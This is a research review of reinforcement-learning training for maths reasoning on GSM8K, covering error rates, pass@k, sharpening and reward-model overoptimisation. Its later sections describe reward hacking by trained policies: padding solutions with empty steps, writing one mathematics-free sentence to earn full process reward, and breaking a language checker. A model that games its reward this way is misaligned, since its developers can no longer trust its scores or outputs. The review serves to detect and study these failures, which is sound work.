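In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong final number. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. To measure reasoning error, raters read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per model and marked the first major mistake.

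In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on every outing, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. The answer is correct, so it counts as a success on GSM8K.

For the version trained on outcomes alone, the team gave the model five worked examples in its prompt and had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate the step-by-step solutions that come with GSM8K. Other versions used a reward model in training, at test time, or both. At test time, every version generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model's help. The last column below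 combines the two error rates into the share of all problems with a right answer and no wrong step.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error (range) | Right answer, sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the answer check | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 61.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 68.8% |
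| Imitation, then answer check | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 70.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the answer check | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 73.1% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 81.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 84.3% |
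| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 83.8% |

The methods in the first two rows differ by only 1.2 points in final-answer error, but by about 7 points in the share of sound solutions. They would look nearly equal from their GSM8K scores alone.

The ranges show how far the raters disagreed. The low end counts an error only if both raters found one, and the high end counts it if either did. Imitation has the lower reasoning error at both ends, but with 200 solutions per model, the gap between 7.9% and 4.8% is within sampling error. The team also used test error to choose the best of five training rounds, which makes the results in the reinforcement-learning rows look slightly better than they should.

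An outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors although it was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Its step-by-step scores agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may apply only to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

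Sound reasoning steps also seemed to make wrong answers easier to catch. When the system could decline to answer the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell to about a fifth of its previous level for the imitation-trained model and about a third for the model trained on answers alone.

Much smaller models now achieve lower error rates than these with a single answer. Later work on process rewards often reported only final-answer accuracy. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) trained a process reward model without human labels, judging each step by how often continuations from it reached the right answer. PPO with a reward after each step then raised a Mistral-7B model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When the reward model was also used to choose among the trained model's answers, these scores rose to 89.1% and 43.5%.

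The PPO run with an outcome reward model that Gao and colleagues reported also started at 77.9%, and it reached 81.8%. The 2.3-point advantage for *Math-Shepherd* is within sampling error, which at this level is about 2.9 points for two independent scores. Even a clear advantage would not have shown that the steps were better, because both the step labels and the test depended on final answers. (A policy can also learn to exploit a process reward model, as the next section describes.)

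### Why an answer check rewards sound reasoning only on average

A verifiable reward treats a lucky answer and a well-argued one alike, but it can still favour good reasoning if good reasoning succeeds more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work this out for GRPO. Let p be the share of answers with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of answers,

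average advantage of sound reasoning = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

average advantage of flawed reasoning = −p(α − β) / σ

With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these come to +0.61 and −0.61, so training shifts the policy towards sound reasoning. However, each flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer gets an advantage of +0.82, the same as a sound solution with the right answer.

The pressure weakens on easy problems. If α is 1 and β is 0.95, the averages shrink to +0.16 and −0.16. The policy then answers correctly 97.5% of the time, so all eight answers in a group are correct 82% of the time, and such a group provides no signal. A bad habit that rarely causes a wrong answer can therefore persist through a long training run.

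Wen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a published variant of GRPO, and had a smaller reasoning model grade its reasoning steps. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first updates onward. After 180 training steps, the trained model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

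### Pass@k

A single-answer score also does not show whether training added ability or made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Researchers usually distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Accuracy with one sampled answer is pass@1.

Sampling exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. The standard method samples a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random set of k from those n would include a correct answer:

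pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 8 answers are correct and k is 4, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.68 here and is too low on average.

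Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, and another always solves seven of them and never solves the other three:

| k | Each problem solved 30% of the time | Seven always solved, three never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.70 |

If the first model is the starting checkpoint and the second is the trained policy, training has raised accuracy by 40 points, but the model can no longer solve three of the problems. Researchers call this "sharpening". A user who asks once is much better off with the trained policy, but someone who can easily check many answers would prefer the starting checkpoint.

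It is hard to establish by sampling that a model never solves a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail on all of 16 attempts 85% of the time, and on all of 128 attempts 28% of the time. But a language model also gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so with enough samples it could solve almost any problem. Pass@k is therefore informative only at values of k that someone could actually run, and the dispute below is partly about which values those are.

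### Evidence for sharpening

*DeepSeekMath* reported early evidence in 2024 that a higher maths score may not mean better reasoning. The team sampled repeatedly from its 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO, on both GSM8K and MATH. Training raised the accuracy of majority voting, which takes the most common of K answers, but did not raise pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K answers is correct.

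The florist problem, whose answer is 24, shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting checkpoint answers 24 in 30% of its attempts and 22 in 40%. The majority vote will usually be 22, although at least one of 16 attempts will almost always be 24. If training changes the shares to 45% for 24 and 30% for 22, the vote will usually be correct, but pass@16 can hardly rise because it was already 99.7%. *DeepSeekMath* concluded that the gain seemed to come from promoting correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones. It suggested that one reason might be that the model had already seen the training questions during instruction tuning.

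In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea much more widely. For maths, they mainly compared base models, which have had pretraining but no separate instruction tuning, with versions that the SimpleRL project had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The base models were Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings. The team sampled 128 answers per problem on GSM8K and 1,024 on the small competition tests.

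The trained policies led at small k on all six maths tests, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter policy solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and 4 more. Coding and visual reasoning tests gave similar curves. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed above its base model at every k.

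Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

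By step 150, the policy was about 2.5 times as likely as the base model to solve an Omni-MATH test problem at the first attempt, while pass@256 had hardly changed. By step 450, pass@256 was 5.2 points below its starting value, or about two standard errors. On MATH-500, the changes in pass@256 amount to five problems or fewer. The team also compared six training algorithms. All of them ended with a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model, and three matched or slightly exceeded it on the Omni-MATH test. These results are better evidence that training added little new ability than that it caused a general loss of ability.

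GSM8K itself shows the crossing in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), which also tested DEEP-GRPO, a version of GRPO designed to explore more:

| Answers per problem | Base model | GRPO | GRPO minus base model | DEEP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.8 | 78.7 | +14.9 | 82.2 |
| 32 | 82.0 | 84.6 | +2.6 | 88.9 |
| 64 | 87.7 | 86.8 | −0.9 | 91.2 |
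| 128 | 91.4 | 88.4 | −3.0 | 92.9 |

With plain GRPO, the 15-point lead at k = 8 became a 3-point deficit at k = 128. A study that stopped at 32 answers would have missed the reversal.

In a smaller test, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. The paper found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, but that a much larger gain came from formatting.

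### Why rare answers matter

A calculation in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of automated theorem proving, helps explain these curves. Suppose training makes every correct answer 20% more likely. A problem with a 30% success rate rises to 36%, which adds 6 points to pass@1 but only 0.3 points to pass@16. A problem with a 1% success rate rises to 1.2%, which adds 0.2 points to pass@1 but 2.7 points to pass@16. Gains at large k therefore have to come from answers that were unlikely before training.

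GRPO can reinforce a rare correct answer only after the model samples it. When the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer.

The reward can change the outcome too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with several rewards. Their own reward model, Q-RM, gives a score to each token:

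| Training | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 63.1 | 88.0 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward model | 68.9 | 87.5 |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 66.3 | 88.0 |
| PPO with Q-RM | 72.2 | 92.5 |

Only Q-RM raised both scores here. The reward models had the same size and training data, so Q-RM did not have access to a stronger model's knowledge that the others lacked. But the comparison stops at 16 answers, and in a related test the Q-RM policy's lead over policies trained with other reward models had narrowed by 32. The comparison therefore does not show whether the supervised model would catch up at 128.

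### Replies that grade the reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues accept that base models catch up on pass@k, but argue that many of their successes at large k are lucky. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only attempts that pass both checks.

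When pass@k counted only correct answers reached through sound reasoning, a policy trained from Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024, although the base model had caught up on ordinary pass@k. AIME 2025 appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the result there. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model solved those problems soundly within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

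The result depends on the grader, a model with 8 billion parameters. Suppose a base model's 1,024 attempts at a problem include 20 right answers, all with flawed reasoning, and the grader wrongly accepts each flawed solution 5% of the time. There is then a 64% chance that it accepts at least one and the problem is wrongly counted as solved. The grader can also wrongly reject sound solutions, which matters most when a model has very few of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues graded each solution several times and found the AIME gap under lenient, strict and majority rules, so random grading errors are unlikely to have produced it. But if the grader consistently preferred the trained policy's style, that bias would remain under all three rules.

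Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained policy did so for 23. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's success on GSM8K. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained policy, but these are too few problems to settle the disagreement there.

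### Training directly from a pretraining checkpoint

The result may also depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. To test this, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, June 2026). From each checkpoint, they trained one model with GRPO alone, one with supervised training on written solutions, and one with supervised training followed by GRPO. The training problems resembled those in GSM8K.

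Direct GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on the GSM8K test. At a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. In the usual order, supervised training first raised pass@32 considerably, and GRPO then raised pass@1 while pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during supervised training, so GRPO mainly refined them. This explanation fits *DeepSeekMath*, which also reused questions from its instruction tuning.

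It fits Yue and colleagues' results less well, because their maths policies also started from base models without a separate supervised stage. Qwen2.5 may have been pretrained on many worked solutions, so that it behaved like a model with supervised training. Or the two studies may have measured different parts of the same curve. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 answers, and plain GRPO was still ahead of its base model at that point in the GSM8K table above.

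The study has other limits. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the published scores for those checkpoints come from runs that did. The pretraining checkpoints had eight worked examples in their prompts while the trained models had none, so their scores are not strictly comparable, although eight examples gave the checkpoints their best results. On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO worked less well until the team added more maths to the pretraining data. On GSM8K, supervised training on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave better coverage (a higher pass@32) than direct GRPO.

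The studies can be reconciled if reinforcement learning finds new solutions to problems that a model has some chance of solving but has not yet learned to solve well. GSM8K contains many such problems for a weak checkpoint and few for a strong one.

### What one answer per problem can settle

A single-sample GSM8K score measures how often a user who asks once will get the correct final answer. For many uses this is what matters, and an increase is a real improvement whatever caused it. But the score cannot show whether the policy can solve problems it could not solve before.

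A rise from 78% to 85%, or about 92 problems, could come from 230 problems that the starting checkpoint solved half the time and the policy now solves 90% of the time. It could also come from 97 problems that the checkpoint never solved and the policy now solves 95% of the time. The score is the same in both cases, and checking which problems changed from wrong to right doesn't distinguish them either, as the 29 problems above show.

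A full answer requires sampling both models many times. With 128 samples for each of 1,319 problems, that is about 169,000 samples per model. A check that needs less compute is to sample the starting checkpoint 64 or more times on only the problems the policy newly solves. Sampling the policy the same way on the problems it newly fails gives some idea of whether its range has narrowed.

Even this stops working well near the ceiling. A starting checkpoint that scores 91% with one answer fails on about 119 problems, and by the higher estimate given earlier, about that many may have faulty answer keys. If that estimate is right, few of the failures can reveal new ability. Faulty keys distort the score more when k is large, because a model that produces the wrong keyed number in 2% of its attempts has a 92% chance of matching it at least once in 128 attempts. The base model may also have memorised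 some test questions, which would raise its pass@k without any reasoning.

Policies with the same high score can also differ in how often their steps are correct. Suppose two policies both answer 95% of the problems correctly, but 3% of one policy's right answers and 12% of the other's contain a wrong step. The first then solves 92% of the problems without a wrong step, and the second solves 84%. Grading 200 right answers from each, as Uesato and colleagues did, would normally be enough to detect that difference, provided that the raters agree on what counts as a mistake.

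## Detecting reward hacking

A policy can also raise its training score without solving more problems or reasoning better, by writing answers that the scorer overrates. In the worst cases, this reward hacking ruins the model, which is obvious from its GSM8K score. Milder cases are harder to see, because a policy that exploits a faulty checker may still finish far above its starting checkpoint. Detecting them requires training records and extra tests of the policy's answers.

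### Why a policy drifts towards the scorer's mistakes

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even when the scorer rated them too highly. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy solves a problem 10% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts the 10 correct ones and about 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the policy solves the problem only 1% of the time, five in six rewarded answers are wrong.

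If these wrong answers have nothing in common, their effects on the policy mostly cancel out. But if they share a feature, such as a particular layout, each update makes that feature more common, and the checker makes more mistakes in the next round.

Learned reward models also become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward models were trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more comparisons of the starting checkpoint's answers doesn't fully solve this. A reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere will still be most accurate on answers that the policy no longer writes.

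### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before optimizing it against a reward model does harm. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions with this model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked how the large model scored the policy's answers.

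Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly the scorer's errors pull it back down. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curves look like this:

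| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| d at the peak | 1 | 2.72 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 1 | 7.4 |
| True reward at the peak | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| d at which the whole gain has gone | 2 | 7.39 |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak in this example comes at six or seven samples and the gain falls to zero at about 147. Halving b moves the best-of-n peak from d = 1 to d = 2, but the reinforcement-learning peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train against them for longer.

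The two columns use the same values of a and b only for illustration. The fitted values differed between the methods, and reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same reward. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small changes. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because the team fitted it on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

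The small reward model's score kept rising after the true reward started to fall, so a developer who watches only the training reward can't see the peak. Random noise in the scores explains part of the gap between the two. If the noise and the true reward are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward is expected to rise by 1 when the score rises by 2. But this kind of noise never makes the true reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping.

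In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without it. This result may depend on the training settings.

More preference data also lets a policy move further, though the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the gain by about 41%. The law leaves out constants, so it doesn't give a safe KL value for a particular GSM8K run.

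### Random errors in an answer checker

Two rates describe an answer checker's mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Together they give a single measure of how well the checker separates right from wrong:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

average reward = false-positive rate + J × accuracy

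A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A policy that solves 60% of the problems then gets an average reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52. If it improves to 70%, its average reward rises to 0.59, so a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the reward by 0.07.

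Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this affects GRPO when the errors are random. The average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At 60% accuracy in this example, the gap is 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect checker. The policy learns more slowly, but in theory it eventually reaches the same accuracy as long as J is above zero. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards in training on Python tasks, the results changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

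Real training runs stop before the theory's limit, so random errors can also lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the Python policies ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a clean checker.

Some policies tolerate much more reward noise than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts that learning would at worst be slower.

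### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi's main finding, from their 58 studies, is that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do far more harm than random errors at the same rate, because the policy makes them more frequent. A checker might accept 2% of wrong answers at the start and nearly all of them a few hundred updates later. Its J, excellent before training, would then be close to zero.

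The clearest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums with three to six decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and planted different errors in the checker. With an error-free checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 85.6%.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format and then improved as usual. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to cause errors in the program that identified the language.

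False positives did more damage. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, after which the reward gave little signal for improving the policy. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain harmless opening word, but fell to 0.6% when the accepted word was associated with writing code and inventing its output.

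A developer would notice the last of these failures immediately, but the run that ended at 64.3% would look like a success because it gained more than 40 points over the starting checkpoint. Only a comparison with the run that used the sound checker shows that the faulty checker lowered the final score by 21 points.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. In the earlier group of eight answers, the two correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong answer, their average advantage is +0.58. Rewarding the trigger also reinforces some good reasoning, and accuracy tends to level off. If the trigger appears only in wrong answers, the average is −0.58. A frequent trigger of this kind can make the policy collapse, while a rare one usually disappears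 before the policy learns to use it.

A checker's low error rate before training is therefore only weak evidence that training will go well. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it wrongly accepted fewer answers at first than a checker that accepted them on both sides, but training went worse. The one-sided errors steadily pushed the policy towards answers that were wrong in the same direction.

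Checkers with natural faults can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a policy trained on MATH against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into outputs with no solution. If half of all runs collapse, three runs in a row will all avoid collapse 12.5% of the time, so one good run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

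Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy can't exploit them. In a study by Zhang, also in the synthesis, incomplete tests of computer programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. However, the synthesis's evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and several of the main results come from a single run.

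### Step rewards that paid for padding

On maths, the best-documented hacks involve process reward models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and an answer check, then tried adding learned rewards. The scores are for the MATH test, with the model always choosing its most likely token:

| Reward | MATH accuracy |
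|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Answer check and raw step rewards, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Answer check and clipped step rewards | 30.3% |
| Answer check and differenced step rewards | 30.7% |
| Answer check and step rewards with both repairs | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimated what the answer check already measured. The raw step rewards seriously harmed training because the policy received their sum. A correct final answer earned 5 and each step up to 1, so six needless steps at 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem. Even steps scored at 0.1 or 0.2 added to the total, so the policy learned to write many short, empty steps.

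The first fix, clipping, replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.5. Since no step's reward can be positive, the policy can no longer increase its total reward by adding steps.

The second repair sets each step's reward to its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no reward, since the answer check covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. The total is 0.9, the score of the first step, and it stays the same however many steps the policy adds at the end.

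Both repairs stopped the collapse, but neither clearly beat the plain answer check. The combined version was 0.9 points ahead, but on MATH's 5,000 test problems, two independent scores at this level must differ by about 1.8 points to be clearly distinguishable. Two simpler remedies, a fixed penalty per step and averaging over steps, failed because when the team added repeated steps to correct solutions, the padded versions could still score higher than the originals.

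On GSM8K, training with the answer check and both repairs raised the same model from 50.2% to 68.8%. Most of the stronger models gained 1 or 2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct stayed at 95.6% with greedy decoding but rose from 80.7% to 95.1% with sampling. Before this training, it tended to produce strange characters when sampled, so much of the 14-point gain probably came from fixing this.

### A process reward model in place of the answer check

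In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using GRPO with an answer check, and another with the check replaced by the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The first scored 71.11% on GSM8K and the second 31.16%. These are final scores, so they don't show whether accuracy fell during either run, but the comparison does isolate the effect of the reward.

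This is the same reward model that caused the collapse in Singh and colleagues' pilot, but the damage varied widely. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two scores were 92.33% and 92.00%, a difference of about four problems. The larger model may have been less susceptible, but its training also had a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 512 and updated only a small set of added weights, which restricts how much a policy can change.

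The reward model also contained useful information. The small policy scored 71.00% when it was trained with the reward model only on questions where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and with the answer check on the rest. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained only on MATH problems that the model almost never solved. Training with the reward model alone led to 64.5% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for the answer check, which rarely had a correct answer to reward.

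A second reward model helped expose the hacking. On hard problems, the policy trained on the first reward model got an average score of 0.51 from it but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. The policy trained with the team's own method, which is more selective about when and how it uses the step scores, got 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both policies solved under 2% of these problems, so checking answers barely distinguished them. High-scoring wrong answers also tended to be longer and have more steps than low-scoring ones.

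### High rewards for unsolved problems

In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained the same small model on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, with a process reward model as the only reward. With a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics, which gave the reward model no wrong step to penalise.

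These problems were far too hard for the model, so it had little accuracy to lose and could rarely earn reward by solving them. A small model can do so much more often on GSM8K. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which outputs these reward models score highly than of how a GSM8K run would usually end.

The team also tested how much of the Skywork reward depended on wording. They had a language model rephrase the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again. The starting checkpoint's answers had averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased ones 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

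(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

The other 57% is not necessarily better reasoning, because rephrasing keeps a solution's structure and length, which the reward model may also overrate. Rephrasing can also slightly lower any answer's score, so a stricter test would rephrase the starting checkpoint's answers too. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered scores from a larger Skywork model by about 0.02. Allowing for a drop of that size would reduce the 43% to about 38%.

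### What to log during training

The most useful way to detect reward hacking is to track true accuracy alongside the training reward, measured at regular intervals on problems outside the training set. The 1,000 or so problems held back from the GSM8K training set for choosing a checkpoint are suitable, and give a standard error of about 1.1 points at 85% accuracy. If the reward is an answer check, the evaluator should score these problems with a different answer extractor, because reusing the same one would repeat its mistakes.

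*Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal questions with GRPO, shows what such a log can reveal early in a run:

| Training step | KL divergence | Training reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, so the fall from 42 correct answers to 28 is just over two standard errors. But the trend continued, and on a set of 320 questions the finished model newly failed 141 and newly solved 4. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

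The KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a low value doesn't show that a run is safe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had warned that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. A sudden rise in KL divergence is still a reason to look at the answers, and so is a change in any of these:

- The average length and number of steps, along with the share of answers that hit the length limit. Longer answers may simply contain more reasoning, so length is most suspicious when it rises and accuracy doesn't.
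- The share of answers in the requested format. This caught the drift away from boxed answers under Singh and colleagues' lenient checker.
- The correlation between reward and correctness over recent answers. In *Better Call Reward* it stayed near zero while the average reward climbed.
- The share of questions on which every answer gets full reward. If this approaches 100% while true accuracy is much lower, the policy has probably found a false positive.

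### Testing the policy's answers

After training, the evaluator can repeat the rephrasing test on answers from the starting checkpoint and the trained policy, and score both sets with a second reward model. A large drop in score after rephrasing, or a gain that doesn't appear under the second reward model, suggests that the policy has learned quirks of the original reward model. Two reward models trained on similar data may share weaknesses, so agreement between them is less informative than disagreement.

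Someone should also read the answers. A random sample of 50 will include at least one hack 92% of the time if 5% of the answers contain one, but only 39% of the time if 1% do. It is better to start with the wrong answers that have the highest rewards, since hacks are most likely to appear there.

Finally, the evaluator should measure the checker's errors on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. This means reading some accepted answers and some rejected ones, then scaling up. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs at each point:

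| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the checker accepts | 700 | 900 |
| Wrong answers among 100 accepted ones | 4 | 15 |
| Correct answers among 100 rejected ones | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated true accuracy | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 63% |
| False-negative rate | 8% | 3% |
| J | 0.81 | 0.35 |

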